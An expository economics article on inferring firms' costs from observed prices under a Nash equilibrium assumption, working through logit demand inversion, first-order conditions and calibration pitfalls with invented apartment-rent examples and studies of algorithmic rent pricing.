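# Inferring Costs from Observed Prices by Assuming a Nash Equilibrium, and What This Can Show about Algorithmic Pricing

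## Background: prices, unseen costs and the competitive benchmark

Economists in industrial organization, the study of how firms compete, often infer a firm's costs from its prices, because prices are usually easy to find and costs are not. Anyone can look up a landlord's asking rent, for example, but hardly anyone outside the company knows what it costs to let one more apartment. To infer costs, economists estimate how buyers respond to prices, assume that the observed prices form a Nash equilibrium (a state in which no firm could earn more by changing its own price alone), and solve for the costs that would make this assumption true.

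To judge whether a price is too high, we need to know the firm's cost, because the comparison is with the price that competing firms would have charged the same customers at the same cost. Gandhi and Nevo (2021) point out in *Empirical Models of Demand and Supply in Differentiated Products Industries* that a high price alone is not enough to distinguish collusion from competition, since it can come from a high cost as well as from a high markup. We can infer the cost, but only by assuming how the firms behave, which is often what is in dispute.

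### Two apartment buildings

A small invented market is enough to introduce most of the vocabulary. Two buildings, A and B, stand in the same neighborhood and have different owners. Demand is the relation between prices and the amount that buyers take. Here the number of apartments that A fills is

$$q_A = 100 - 0.08\,p_A + 0.04\,p_B$$

with rents in dollars a month, and B's demand is the same with the letters exchanged. If A raises its rent by 100 dollars, it loses eight tenants. Four of them move to B, and the other four take the outside option, which means that they rent in neither building.

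A product's own-price elasticity is the percentage change in its sales when its price rises by one percent. If both buildings charge 1,500 dollars, each fills 40 apartments. If A then raises its rent by one percent, it loses 1.2 of its 40 tenants, or three percent, so the elasticity is −3.

Marginal cost is what it costs a firm to sell one more unit. For a landlord, that includes cleaning, wear and the agent's commission, but not the mortgage, which is due even if the apartment is empty. It also includes an opportunity cost, the value of what the firm gives up by selling now. For example, a landlord who signs a year's lease in February cannot let the same apartment in June, when somebody might pay more. Accounts do not record that loss, so economists use a shadow cost, which is the cost, including forgone future revenue, that makes an observed price optimal under the model they have assumed.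 The markup is price minus marginal or shadow cost. If the shadow cost is 1,000 dollars in both buildings, the markup at a rent of 1,500 dollars is 500 dollars.

The remaining factor is conduct, or how firms set prices relative to one another. The owners of A and B may each maximize the profit of their own building, or they may set both rents as a single owner would. If they act separately, economists usually predict the static Nash equilibrium in prices, also called Bertrand competition, where no firm can raise its current profit by changing only its own price. In this market the equilibrium rent is 1,500 dollars. With B at 1,500, A earns 20,000 dollars a month by charging the same, and 19,992 if it raises or lowers its rent by ten dollars. Under joint profit maximization, the rent would be 1,750 dollars in both buildings, because a single owner would take into account that half the tenants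 who leave A move to B.

| Rent in both buildings (dollars) | Apartments filled in each | Markup (dollars) | Monthly profit of each (dollars) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 (equal to marginal cost) | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| 1,500 (static Nash) | 40 | 500 | 20,000 |
| 1,750 (joint profit maximum) | 30 | 750 | 22,500 |

Separate owners would find it hard to stay at 1,750. If B charged that much, A could earn about 25,300 dollars by cutting its rent to about 1,560, so the owners would need some other reason to keep rents at 1,750, such as an agreement or fear of retaliation. Studies of pricing algorithms commonly use the middle row as the competitive level (the Nash benchmark) and the bottom row as the upper reference point (the monopoly benchmark).

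### Why the competitive price lies above cost

The competitive rent of 1,500 dollars is above the apartment's cost of 1,000 because tenants see a difference between A and B. If they saw none, either owner could win all of them by undercutting the other by a dollar, and both would have reason to keep undercutting until the rent fell to 1,000. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2025) gives a price equal to cost as the standard result for firms with identical products and identical costs. It adds that when products differ, equilibrium prices typically lie above marginal cost and below the monopoly price.

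To see why, suppose both buildings in the table charge 1,000 dollars. A fills 60 apartments and earns nothing. If it raises the rent by 100 dollars, it loses eight tenants but earns 100 dollars on each of the 52 who stay because they like A's location or its kitchens enough to pay the difference. Charging exactly cost is therefore never A's best choice, whatever B's owner intends and even if the two owners never communicate. The incentive to raise the rent ends at 1,500 dollars, where the extra rent from tenants who stay equals the profit lost on those who leave. For a firm with one product, this means the markup, as a share of the price, equals one divided by the elasticity without its minus sign. Here the markup is 500 dollars on a price of 1,500, or one third.

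So a positive markup is not evidence of collusion. Bresnahan (1987), in *Competition and Collusion in the American Automobile Industry*, notes that firms have some market power even in the "competitive" version of his model, where "competitive" means that they act separately.

The size of a markup can still be informative if there is an independent figure to compare it with. The American breakfast cereal industry, with margins of around 45 percent of price, was long a standard example of suspected collusive pricing. Gandhi and Nevo describe a 2001 article in which Nevo estimated demand for the 25 leading brands and computed the margins that different kinds of conduct would produce. Nash pricing by the brands' actual owners gave an average margin of 42 percent. Joint pricing of all 25 brands gave 73 percent, with a confidence interval from 62 to 97. He could reject full collusion but not Nash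 pricing, so product differentiation and firms' ownership of several brands were enough to account for the high margins. The comparison depended on the 45 percent figure, which did not come from his pricing model.

### Where the inference came from

Into the 1980s, most empirical work on market power compared whole industries. A researcher would regress accounting profit on a measure of concentration, such as the combined market share of the four largest firms. Einav and Levin (2010), in *Empirical Industrial Organization*, describe two weaknesses of this approach. Concentration and profit depend on many of the same underlying factors, so a correlation between them does not show whether either causes the other. And accountants do not try to report marginal cost as economists define it.

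The second weakness can reverse a conclusion. In 1955 American carmakers built 45 percent more cars than in the years on either side and sold them at lower quality-adjusted prices, while the accounting profits of the five largest companies rose by nearly three quarters over 1954. Bresnahan argued that competition had intensified, although judging by the accounts alone, it would seem to have weakened. Car companies have large fixed costs, which accountants spread smoothly over many years, so a year of high sales looks profitable whatever the gap between price and marginal cost.

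*Estimating Cost Function Parameters Without Using Cost Data* (Rosse, 1970) had already inferred costs without accounting data, using only output and prices across daily newspapers. It estimated the demand functions together with the equations that must hold if a publisher maximizes profit, and obtained the parameters of the cost function from the two. The same reasoning applies to the apartment buildings. An outsider who sees a rent of 1,500 dollars and knows that the elasticity is −3 can compute the profit-maximizing markup, 500 dollars, and subtract it to get an inferred cost of 1,000 dollars.

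Bresnahan applied the idea to an industry with several competing firms, in work published in 1981 and in the 1987 article. He solved a model of the car market twice, once with each company maximizing its own profit and once with all of them maximizing their combined profit, and tested which solution fitted each year better. The two solutions differ in how close substitutes are priced. Under competition, a car sells at close to marginal cost if a rival company makes a very similar one, while under collusion the rival's car has little effect on the price. His tests favored the collusive solution for 1954 and 1956 and the competitive one for 1955, which he interpreted as a one-year price war.

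His demand model was restrictive. It ranked all cars on a single scale of quality, so that each competed only with its immediate neighbors, and it assumed that buyers cared only about features the researcher could measure. The second assumption can lead to wrong cost estimates. A building with an appealing feature missing from the data can have both high rents and few vacancies, so a simple comparison across buildings can make tenants seem less sensitive to rent than they are. If this led the outsider to estimate an elasticity of −2 instead of −3, the inferred cost would fall from 1,000 dollars to 750.

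In 1994, Steven Berry published a remedy. He showed how to run a demand model backwards, from each product's observed market share to the average value buyers place on it, including the part the researcher cannot see. In *Automobile Prices in Market Equilibrium*, Berry, Levinsohn and Pakes (1995) combined this inversion with buyers whose tastes differ along several dimensions and the assumption that carmakers' prices form a Nash equilibrium. Using mostly data on individual car models, they estimated demand and cost parameters for essentially every model sold in the United States over twenty years. Their approach, known as BLP, became the standard method in the field.

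Antitrust economists use the same logic to simulate mergers. They infer costs from the prices before the merger, hold those costs fixed, put the merging products under one owner and solve for the new equilibrium. If A and B merged, the simulated rent would rise from 1,500 dollars to 1,750. Werden and Froeb (1994), in *The Effects of Mergers in Differentiated Products Industries*, assumed Nash prices and constant marginal costs and simulated hypothetical mergers among American long-distance telephone companies. Only the mergers involving AT&T looked likely to reduce welfare significantly.

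Einav and Levin thought the practice of inferring costs from prices was "a bit too seductive". They complained that researchers sometimes set aside real cost data as imperfect when they could have used the data as a check.

### Calibration and estimation

Studies that infer costs usually set some of a model's parameters by estimation and others by calibration. *Calibration* (Dawkins, Srinivasan and Whalley, 2001) describes calibration as a deterministic calculation of parameter values consistent with the data, whereas estimation relies on econometrics. Estimation uses more observations than parameters, so the model doesn't fit every observation exactly. The size of the errors gives the researcher a measure of uncertainty and sometimes grounds for rejecting the model. Calibration uses just enough parameters to match the given figures exactly.

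The number 100 in the demand equation above could be a calibrated parameter. Given the two slopes, it is the only value at which the model predicts 40 filled apartments at a rent of 1,500 dollars. If 45 apartments had been filled at that rent, the calibrator would have chosen 105, and the model would have fit just as perfectly. A perfect fit of this kind is therefore no evidence that the model is right.

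Werden (1997), *Simulating the Effects of Differentiated Products Mergers*, is a guide for practitioners that divides the analysis into a "front end" and a "back end". The analyst estimates elasticities in the front end, then calibrates the demand system to pre-merger prices and shares and recovers marginal costs in the back end. Recovering costs requires an assumption about firms' conduct. Werden considered Bertrand competition the only reasonable one in most instances, and said that most economists seemed to agree.

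Berry and his coauthors went beyond calibrating costs by estimating how cost varies with a car's characteristics and allowing for error. Many later researchers estimate demand alone. An important reason, given by Conlon and Gortmaker (2020) in *Best Practices for Differentiated Products Demand Estimation with PyBLP*, is that a researcher who does not know the firms' conduct may write down the wrong pricing equations. Leaving those equations out keeps the mistake from affecting the demand estimates, but it will still affect any costs the researcher infers from them.

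### Algorithms and the word "supracompetitive"

Bichler and colleagues cite an estimate that by 2015 algorithms helped set the prices of roughly a third of the 1,600 top products on Amazon. Such programs learn from the results of their own past prices, and several of them learning at the same time will not necessarily reach the Nash equilibrium. In a widely cited 2020 simulation, Calvano and colleagues had programs that learn by trial and error compete in an artificial market, and found that their prices could settle above the equilibrium level.

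The competitive benchmark can be calculated exactly in an artificial market, where the researcher sets the costs and the demand, but not in a real one. Assad and colleagues compared margins at German petrol stations before and after the stations adopted pricing software. In places with two competing stations, margins rose by 28 percent once both had adopted it, while stations without a local competitor showed no change. This pattern suggests weaker competition more than software that is better at estimating demand, since stations without a local competitor would also have gained from better estimates. However, the comparison does not show how far the final prices were from a Nash equilibrium, because measuring that distance requires information about costs.

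A price above the Nash benchmark is supracompetitive whatever its cause, so the word does not imply that firms agreed on the price. The term "algorithmic collusion" can mislead here, because Bichler and colleagues, like many others, apply it to high prices that learning programs reach without any agreement or instructions to reach them. In most jurisdictions firms may lawfully arrive at high prices without communicating, which is why the antitrust case against RealPage, a seller of rent-setting software, depended on more than the level of rents. The benchmark is also static, meaning that it treats firms as competing only once. When the same firms compete repeatedly, a price above the one-period Nash level can itself be an equilibrium, provided each firm expects a price cut to bring retaliation.

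Prices can rise above the competitive level without any agreement or threat of retaliation. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (Baek, Farias and Wu, 2026) analyzes firms that fit a demand curve to their own past prices and sales and ignore competitors' prices. When rents in A and B happen to rise together, A loses fewer tenants than it would have lost by raising its rent alone. Its software therefore underestimates how sensitive tenants are to A's rent and recommends a rent above A's true best response. The paper also tests this rule in a simulation of Boston apartment rents to find out how far it could push prices in a realistic market, with shadow costs chosen so that the observed rents are the Nash benchmark.

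## The demand side: fixed effects that reproduce observed market shares

To infer a landlord's cost from the rent, we need to know how many tenants the landlord would lose by charging more. For buildings A and B, two slopes were enough, one for a building's own rent and one for its neighbor's. But the Boston simulation by Baek and colleagues has 801 rentals, and a separate slope for every pair would mean more than 640,000 numbers. Economists usually avoid this by modeling how a household chooses among apartments and deriving all the slopes from that model.

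### The logit share formula

In the simplest such model, called logit, each apartment has a score, $\alpha p_j + \xi_j$. Here $p_j$ is the rent of apartment $j$ and $\alpha$ is the price coefficient, a negative number that is the same for all households. The last term, $\xi_j$, is the demand fixed effect, a constant that stands for everything about the apartment except its rent. The outside option has a score of zero. Each household adds its own random taste for each option to these scores and picks the option with the highest total. If the random tastes follow a particular bell-like curve (the type I extreme value distribution), the share of households that choose apartment $j$ is

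$$s_j = \frac{\exp(\alpha p_j + \xi_j)}{1 + \sum_k \exp(\alpha p_k + \xi_k)}$$

The sum runs over all the apartments in the model. The 1 in the denominator belongs to the outside option, since exp(0) = 1.

This formula is easy to work with, but it implausibly implies that when one rent rises, the tenants who leave spread over the other options in proportion to the shares those options already have. Gandhi and Nevo give the example of a BMW sedan that becomes more expensive. We would expect its buyers to turn to other luxury sedans more than to a Honda Civic, but in the logit model only the market shares of the alternatives matter. The formula imposes this pattern whatever the data, so finding it with a logit model is not evidence that buyers behave this way.

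The usual remedy is to let households differ, which gives the mixed logit model. Baek and colleagues use 920 representative households from the American Community Survey, a large annual census survey, and compute each rental's share as

$$s_j = \sum_h w_h\,\frac{\exp(\alpha_h p_j + x_j'\beta_h + \xi_j)}{1 + \sum_k \exp(\alpha_h p_k + x_k'\beta_h + \xi_k)}$$

where $w_h$ is the fraction of the population that household $h$ represents. The price coefficient $\alpha_h$ now varies with the household's income. The term $x_j'\beta_h$ adds the value that the household places on measured features such as the number of bedrooms, so $\xi_j$ only has to cover what those features miss. In this model, the tenants of an expensive apartment are mostly people whom high rents deter less than others. If they leave, they are more likely than the average household to choose another expensive apartment.

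### Solving for the constants

The data contain rents and shares but not the constants. Berry (1994), in *Estimating Discrete-Choice Models of Product Differentiation*, proposed finding them by "inverting" the share equation. In plain logit this takes one line. Dividing an apartment's share by the outside share $s_0$ cancels the denominator and leaves $\exp(\alpha p_j + \xi_j)$, so

$$\xi_j = \ln(s_j/s_0) - \alpha p_j$$

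Suppose one apartment type rents for $2,000 a month and has a share of 0.2, another rents for $1,800 and has a share of 0.1, and the remaining 0.7 of households choose the outside option. Let the price coefficient be −0.002 per dollar. For the $2,000 apartment, ln(0.2/0.7) is about −1.25, and subtracting −0.002 × 2,000 adds 4, which gives a constant of 2.75. For the $1,800 apartment, the same steps give −1.95 + 3.6 = 1.65. Putting these constants back into the share formula gives shares of 0.2 and 0.1, apart from rounding.

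Mixed logit has no such shortcut, because every household has its own denominator. Berry, Levinsohn and Pakes (1995) instead found the constants by repeated correction. As Conlon and Gortmaker describe the procedure, the researcher guesses the constants, computes the shares they imply, and adds to each constant the logarithm of the observed share minus the logarithm of the predicted one, so the constant falls if the predicted share is too high. The researcher repeats the last two steps until the differences are negligible.

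For example, let half of the households have a price coefficient of −0.001 and the other half −0.003, which keeps the average at −0.002. Starting from the plain logit constants, the predicted shares are 28.4 and 12.0 percent, compared with observed shares of 20 and 10 percent. The first correction lowers the constants to 2.40 and 1.47, which reduces the predicted share of the 2,000-dollar apartment to 24.5 percent. After more rounds, the constants settle at about 1.89 and 0.98, and the predicted shares match the observed ones. Conlon and Gortmaker recommend continuing until the logarithms of the shares agree to at least twelve decimal places, since larger errors would carry over into the rest of the estimation. They also note that the procedure generally needs more rounds when the outside share is small.

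### Why only one set of constants fits

For given price coefficients and other taste parameters, no other constants would reproduce the same shares. Berry's original proof relied on fairly restrictive assumptions, for instance that the score rises linearly with the constant. Berry, Gandhi and Haile (2011), in *Connected Substitutes and Invertibility of Demand*, proved the result under two weaker conditions. The first is that making some products more attractive never raises the total demand for the rest. The second is that a chain of substitution leads from every product to the outside option, even if the product does not compete with the outside option directly. Both conditions hold in plain and mixed logit, where every product competes with every other.

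The proof assumes that two different sets of constants produce the same shares and derives a contradiction. If any apartments have a higher constant in set two than in set one, moving from set one to set two makes that group more attractive and leaves the other apartments the same or less attractive. The first condition implies that the group cannot lose households overall, and the second implies that it must gain some, because at least one apartment in the group competes with an option outside it. The group's total share would then rise, which contradicts the assumption that the shares are the same. So no constant can be higher in set two, and by the same argument none can be lower.

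The argument depends on keeping the outside option's score at zero. If that score could change too, we could add the same number to every score without changing any household's choice. The argument also requires every product to have a positive share. In some models, a product that nobody chooses would still have a share of zero if its constant were lower, so many values of the constant would fit. In logit, no finite constant gives a share of zero.

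### A perfect fit at any price sensitivity

The solution is unique only for a given price coefficient. If we double the coefficient in the two-apartment example to −0.004, the constants become 6.75 and 5.25, and the predicted shares are still exactly 0.2 and 0.1. The table compares what happens when the rent of the 2,000-dollar apartment rises to 2,100 dollars with everything else unchanged.

| Price coefficient | Constants (2,000-dollar and 1,800-dollar apartments) | Predicted shares at observed rents | Share of the dearer apartment at 2,100 dollars |
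| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −0.002 for all households | 2.75 and 1.65 | 20% and 10% | 17.0% |
| −0.004 for all households | 6.75 and 5.25 | 20% and 10% | 14.4% |
| −0.001 for half, −0.003 for half | 1.89 and 0.98 | 20% and 10% | 18.6% |

All three versions fit perfectly, but the predicted loss of tenants is four times as large with −0.004 as with the mixed coefficients, so the inferred costs would also differ. With mixed coefficients, the apartment loses fewer tenants than with a uniform −0.002, although the average coefficient is the same, because about 96 percent of its tenants belong to the less price-sensitive half of the population. The more sensitive half therefore hardly affects what the owner can charge. We can't infer the average sensitivity, or how much households differ, from the fit.

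This happens because the constants absorb whatever the rest of the model leaves unexplained. In the Boston calibration, that includes anything missing from the survey that affects an apartment's appeal, such as a good view, a short walk to the subway or a helpful superintendent. The constants also absorb errors in the data. If the true rent of the 2,000-dollar apartment were 1,900 dollars, its constant would be 0.2 too high (at a coefficient of −0.002), and the shares would still match. Baek and colleagues construct the observed shares from survey weights, which are estimates of how many dwellings each surveyed one represents. A rental with a large weight gets a large share, and the calibration treats this as appeal even if the weight is large because of how the survey drew its sample.

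### Finding the price coefficient

Comparing apartments with different rents can give a misleading measure of price sensitivity. In the two-apartment example, the more expensive apartment has twice the share of the cheaper one. If we assumed that they differed only in rent, the price coefficient would be +0.0035 per dollar, which would imply that tenants prefer higher rents. The likely explanation is again that the more expensive apartment has greater unmeasured appeal, and its owner charges more because of it.

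To separate the effect of rent from that of quality, economists need an instrument, a variable that shifts rents but is unrelated to unmeasured quality. Suppose a tax on the 2,000-dollar apartment leads its owner to charge 2,100 dollars, and nothing else changes. If the apartment's share falls to 17.0 percent, a uniform coefficient of −0.002 fits, and if it falls to 14.4 percent, −0.004 does. But if the city spends the revenue on a park next to the building, the apartment also becomes more attractive, so the tax isn't a valid instrument.

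The researcher tries many values of the unknown parameters, solves for the constants at each one, and keeps the value at which the unexplained part of the constants is unrelated to the instruments. Gandhi and Nevo demonstrate this with a simulated market of 100 products spread along a line, where buyers prefer products close to them. Products in the crowded middle have smaller shares. This could be because buyers dislike traveling, so that close neighbors compete hard for the same people, or because the products in the middle are worse. The researcher can't tell which from shares alone, because for any assumed travel cost, some set of qualities reproduces them. But if the researcher assumes that quality is unrelated to crowding, only the true travel cost gives qualities that fit the assumption. When Gandhi and Nevo doubled the travel cost, the implied qualities became systematically higher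 in the middle, and when they set it to zero, the implied qualities became systematically lower there.

Calder-Wang and Kim (2026), in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, apply a similar idea to apartment buildings in ten American cities between 2009 and 2019. Their instruments measure how closely rival apartments resemble a given one in number of bedrooms, age and building class. An owner with many close rivals must accept a lower markup, so these measures shift rents. Because the study follows buildings over time, it can split each constant into three parts: a permanent one for that type of apartment in that building, one for the neighborhood in that year, and a remainder. Only the remainder has to be unrelated to the instruments. The approach would still fail if developers built similar apartments next door because they expected demand at that spot to grow.

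It is hard to tell from market shares and instruments which households care most about rent, so Calder-Wang and Kim also use census data on who lives where. They choose the taste parameters so that the model reproduces, for example, the correlation between household size and number of bedrooms. They find that renters with higher incomes are less sensitive to price.

### How large is the outside option?

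A researcher must decide who counts as a potential customer before computing market shares. Firms' records show how many apartments they let, but not how many households considered renting one and did something else. Gandhi and Nevo treat the number of potential customers as the researcher's assumption.

In the two-apartment example, suppose the researcher had counted only a third as many households. With the same number of tenants, the shares would be 60 and 30 percent, and the outside share would be 10 percent instead of 70. New constants would again fit the shares perfectly. But because the outside share is smaller, the model would predict that fewer tenants leave when both rents rise. With a coefficient of −0.002 in both cases, a 100-dollar increase would cause the two apartments together to lose about 2 percent of their tenants, compared with 13 percent before.

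In a market with hundreds of small competitors, this matters little for one owner acting alone, because almost all the tenants who leave an apartment go somewhere else, whether or not the model includes that place. It matters a great deal when all rents rise together, as they do in the monopoly benchmark.

Calder-Wang and Kim's products are apartments in professionally managed buildings covered by a commercial database, and their outside option is every other rental in the same neighborhood, which they count from census data. Baek and colleagues instead draw their Boston rentals from the census survey itself. Their 801 products may therefore include apartments of the kind Calder-Wang and Kim counted as the outside option. If so, the outside option is something else, such as buying a home or leaving the area. Baek and colleagues do not report the outside share in their account of the calibration,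 so it is hard to judge how much this affects their results.

### Coefficients from other cities

The Boston data are a single snapshot of rents and shares, with no instrument for estimating price sensitivity. Baek and colleagues therefore took the price and taste coefficients from a 2024 version of Calder-Wang and Kim's study and solved only for the constants. The 2026 version of that study covers ten cities, not including Boston.

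*Reinterpreting demand estimation* (Chen 2025) clarifies what demand models of this kind assume by restating the models as claims about what would happen in a market at other prices. The models allow households within a market to differ widely, but they require "latent homogeneity" across markets, which means that two markets with the same products, prices, shares and measured characteristics must respond identically to any price change. If this is true, and the researcher knows the common relationship, one observed outcome in a market is enough to predict the outcomes at all other prices. The prediction can be wrong if Boston's renters differ from Seattle's in a way that income and the other measured characteristics do not capture. For example, more of them may be students who have to stay near a university. The model's fit to the observed shares cannot be used to detect the error, because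 the constants make the fit perfect with any coefficients.

Chen calls the assumption strong but points out that nobody can predict a single market's response without it. The alternatives are to collect data on individual consumers, to settle for an average over many markets, or to accept a range of answers. Borrowing is also less crude than assigning Boston the average elasticity of other cities, because the price coefficient depends on income and so adjusts to Boston's households.

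Even so, the borrowed numbers may give different results in their new setting. The shadow costs in the Boston simulation correspond to own-price elasticities of about −5.5 to −8.1 for the middle half of the rentals, whereas Calder-Wang and Kim's 2026 version reports a median of −3.26 for individual buildings. Higher rents could explain part of the gap. In a logit model with many products, the elasticity is roughly the price coefficient times the rent, so a coefficient estimated where rents are low produces larger elasticities where they are high. Baek and colleagues also call the price coefficient a decreasing function of log income. Since the coefficient is negative, this would literally make richer renters more sensitive to rent, the opposite of what Calder-Wang and Kim found. Baek and colleagues may have meant that the coefficient's magnitude decreases with income.

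### Holding the constants fixed

After solving for the constants, Baek and colleagues hold them fixed through hundreds of simulated rounds of pricing. Each apartment keeps its view, its location and whatever survey error its constant contains, so only rents can change the shares. This suits a study of pricing rules, because changes in quality would make the effect of the rule harder to isolate. Chen shows that a model of this kind can predict the effects of price changes correctly even if it would be wrong about the effects of changes in the products' characteristics.

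The predictions are less accurate if something inside a constant depends on rents. For example, an owner who collects more rent might spend some of it on upkeep, and so lose fewer tenants than the model predicts. The outside option can cause a similar problem, because the model keeps its score at zero, which assumes that the alternative to renting stays as good as it was on the day of the survey. If rents across a city rose by a fifth, more households might try to buy, which could push up house prices and make leaving the rental market less attractive.

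## The supply side: solving for the shadow costs

Once the demand model has its price coefficients and constants, it predicts how many tenants each apartment would lose at a slightly higher rent. If we also assume that the observed rent was the landlord's best choice, we can solve for the cost.

### One apartment with its own owner

Suppose every apartment belongs to a different owner. The owner of apartment $j$, with shadow cost $\lambda_j$, earns a profit of $(p_j - \lambda_j)\,s_j$ for each household in the market. If the owner raises the rent by one dollar and all other rents stay the same, the tenants who stay pay a dollar more, which is worth about $s_j$. But the share also falls, by the slope of the share in the apartment's own rent, and the owner loses the markup on every tenant who leaves. At the most profitable rent, the gain and the loss cancel:

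$$s_j + (p_j - \lambda_j)\,\frac{\partial s_j}{\partial p_j} = 0$$

This is the first-order condition. Baek and colleagues solve it for the cost of each Boston rental:

$$\lambda_j = p_j + \frac{s_j}{\partial s_j/\partial p_j}$$

The slope is negative, so the cost is below the rent. Byrne, Imai and colleagues (2015), in *Instrument-free Identification and Estimation of Differentiated Products Models*, call the right-hand side marginal revenue. This is the income the owner gains from one more tenant, after subtracting the rent cut the owner must give everyone to attract that tenant. The formula is therefore the textbook rule that a firm sells until marginal revenue equals marginal cost.

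In plain logit, the slope is $\alpha s_j(1 - s_j)$. In the two-apartment example, the price coefficient is −0.002 and the 2,000-dollar apartment has a share of 0.2, so its slope is −0.002 × 0.2 × 0.8, or −0.00032. Dividing the share by the size of the slope gives a markup of 625 dollars, so the inferred cost is 1,375 dollars. The 1,800-dollar apartment has a share of 0.1 and a slope of −0.00018, so its markup is about 556 dollars and its inferred cost is about 1,244 dollars.

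We can also write the formula in terms of the own-price elasticity, which is the slope multiplied by $p_j/s_j$:

$$\frac{\lambda_j}{p_j} = 1 - \frac{1}{|\text{elasticity}|}$$

| Own-price elasticity | Cost as a share of price | Inferred cost at a rent of 2,000 dollars |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −2 | 0.500 | 1,000 |
| −3 | 0.667 | 1,333 |
| −5 | 0.800 | 1,600 |
| −8 | 0.875 | 1,750 |

The calibrated Boston costs mostly fall near the bottom of this table, with quartiles of 0.817 and 0.877 of the rent.

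### Owners with several apartments

An owner of several apartments loses less by raising one rent, because some of the tenants who leave move to another of the owner's apartments. The ownership matrix $H$ records which apartments this applies to. Its entry $H_{jk}$ is 1 if apartments $j$ and $k$ have the same owner and 0 if they do not. The first-order condition for apartment $j$ becomes

$$s_j + \sum_k H_{jk}\,(p_k - \lambda_k)\,\frac{\partial s_k}{\partial p_j} = 0$$

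There is one such equation for each apartment. To solve them together, let $\Delta$ be the matrix with entries $-H_{jk}\,\partial s_k/\partial p_j$. The equations then read $s = \Delta(p - \lambda)$, and the costs are

$$\lambda = p - \Delta^{-1}s$$

If no owner has more than one apartment, all off-diagonal entries of $\Delta$ are zero, and the formula reduces to the earlier one.

Suppose one company owns both apartments in the example. When it raises the rent of the 2,000-dollar apartment by one dollar, that apartment loses 0.00032 of all households, but 0.00004 move to the other one. With $m_1$ and $m_2$ for the two markups, the equations are

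$$0.2 = 0.00032\,m_1 - 0.00004\,m_2$$
$$0.1 = -0.00004\,m_1 + 0.00018\,m_2$$

Both markups are about 714 dollars, so the costs are about 1,286 and 1,086 dollars. These costs are lower than with separate owners because the company has more reason to raise rents. For it not to gain by charging more than 2,000 and 1,800 dollars, each tenant must be more profitable, which at given rents means lower costs.

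Equal dollar markups across a firm's products are a peculiarity of plain logit with constant costs. Morrow and Skerlos (2010) examined equilibrium prices in this setting in *On the Existence of Bertrand-Nash Equilibrium Prices Under Logit Demand* and concluded that Nash pricing "cannot adequately describe" how real firms price several products.

The entries of $H$ can also be fractions. Calder-Wang and Kim use fractions to model landlords who share pricing software and may give some weight to one another's profits.

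The following table collects the inferred costs for several sets of assumptions, including the mixed coefficients from the demand side.

| Owners | Price coefficient | Cost of the 2,000-dollar apartment | Cost of the 1,800-dollar apartment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate | −0.002 | 1,375 | 1,244 |
| Separate | −0.004 | 1,688 | 1,522 |
| Separate | −0.001 for half, −0.003 for half | 590 | 734 |
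| One for both | −0.002 | 1,286 | 1,086 |

### Why almost any prices fit

The procedure guarantees that every row of the table fits the observed rents and shares exactly. The demand constants reproduce the shares, and there is one unknown cost for each first-order condition, so the costs can be set to make every observed rent satisfy its condition.

The procedure fits incorrect data as well as correct data. If a typist had entered the 1,800-dollar rent as 8,100 dollars, the demand constant would have risen to keep the apartment's share at 0.1. With a price coefficient of −0.002, the markup would still be 556 dollars, so the inferred cost would be 7,544 dollars, and the mistaken rent would satisfy the first-order condition just as the true one does. The procedure fails only in special cases, such as when demand does not respond to the rent, because it would then have to divide by a slope of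 zero.

Researchers can impose more structure by modeling cost as a function of observed variables. In the setup that Conlon and Gortmaker describe, an apartment's cost would be a function of its measured characteristics and input prices, plus a remainder. The remainder still makes every equation hold exactly, but if researchers also assume that it is unrelated to certain instruments, they can test that assumption against the data. Baek and colleagues assume nothing about how costs vary across rentals, so they cannot check their calibration this way.

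### Negative costs

The main warning sign is a negative cost. With separate owners, it appears whenever demand for an apartment is inelastic (an elasticity between 0 and −1). If the owner raised the rent by one percent, fewer than one percent of the tenants would leave, so revenue would rise and there would be fewer tenants to serve. The increase would be unprofitable only if each tenant were worth something to the owner beyond the rent, and that extra worth appears in the formula as a negative cost.

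A negative cost is occasionally realistic. A company may sell printers below cost because their buyers will later need ink. For most products, though, a negative cost suggests that the estimated demand is not sensitive enough to price or that the assumed conduct is wrong. Suppose the price coefficient in the two-apartment example were −0.0007. If the apartments had separate owners, their implied costs would be about 214 and 213 dollars, which are low but look plausible. If one owner had both, the implied costs would be about −41 and −241 dollars, even though each apartment's own elasticity is still more negative than −1. Whether a demand estimate passes the check can therefore depend on the assumed conduct.

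The check is also weak, since inferred costs can be badly wrong without being negative. Calder-Wang and Kim estimate an elasticity of −1.30 for all the buildings in their database together. If a single owner had set all those rents, the inferred costs would average roughly a quarter of the rent. That seems low, but it is positive, so checking for negative costs would not rule out a monopoly over every building in the sample.

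Some researchers model the logarithm of cost instead of cost itself. Conlon and Gortmaker note that this forces every cost to be positive. It excludes demand estimates that would imply a negative cost, but it also hides a sign that the model may be wrong.

With the mixed coefficients, the 2,000-dollar apartment has a lower shadow cost than the 1,800-dollar one. We would normally expect the more expensive apartment to have the higher shadow cost, because that cost includes forgone future rent. The model allows the reverse, but it would be a reason to recheck the demand estimates.

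### When the equation holds at the wrong price

A price satisfies the first-order condition if a small change in it would leave profit unchanged to first order. This is true at the price that maximizes profit, but also at a local minimum, and at a local maximum where profit is lower than at some other price.

Suppose 100 households consider renting in a building, and ignore its competitors. Seventy are students with a price coefficient of −0.02, half of whom would rent there at 1,200 dollars a month. The other thirty are professionals with a coefficient of −0.01, half of whom would rent there at 2,400 dollars. At an observed rent of 1,300 dollars, about 8 students and nearly all of the professionals rent there. The elasticity is about −5 and the inferred cost is 1,039 dollars, or 80 percent of the rent. Neither figure looks unusual.

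But a rent of 1,300 dollars earns the owner less than any nearby rent would. At a cost of 1,039 dollars, it earns about 10,000 dollars a month. A rent of 1,250 would earn about 10,300, because more students would come, and 1,350 would earn slightly more than that, because the professionals would stay and pay more. The owner would earn the most, about 30,800 dollars, by giving up on the students and charging about 2,170. The inversion gives a cost at which the first-order condition holds, but no profit-maximizing owner with that cost would charge 1,300 dollars.

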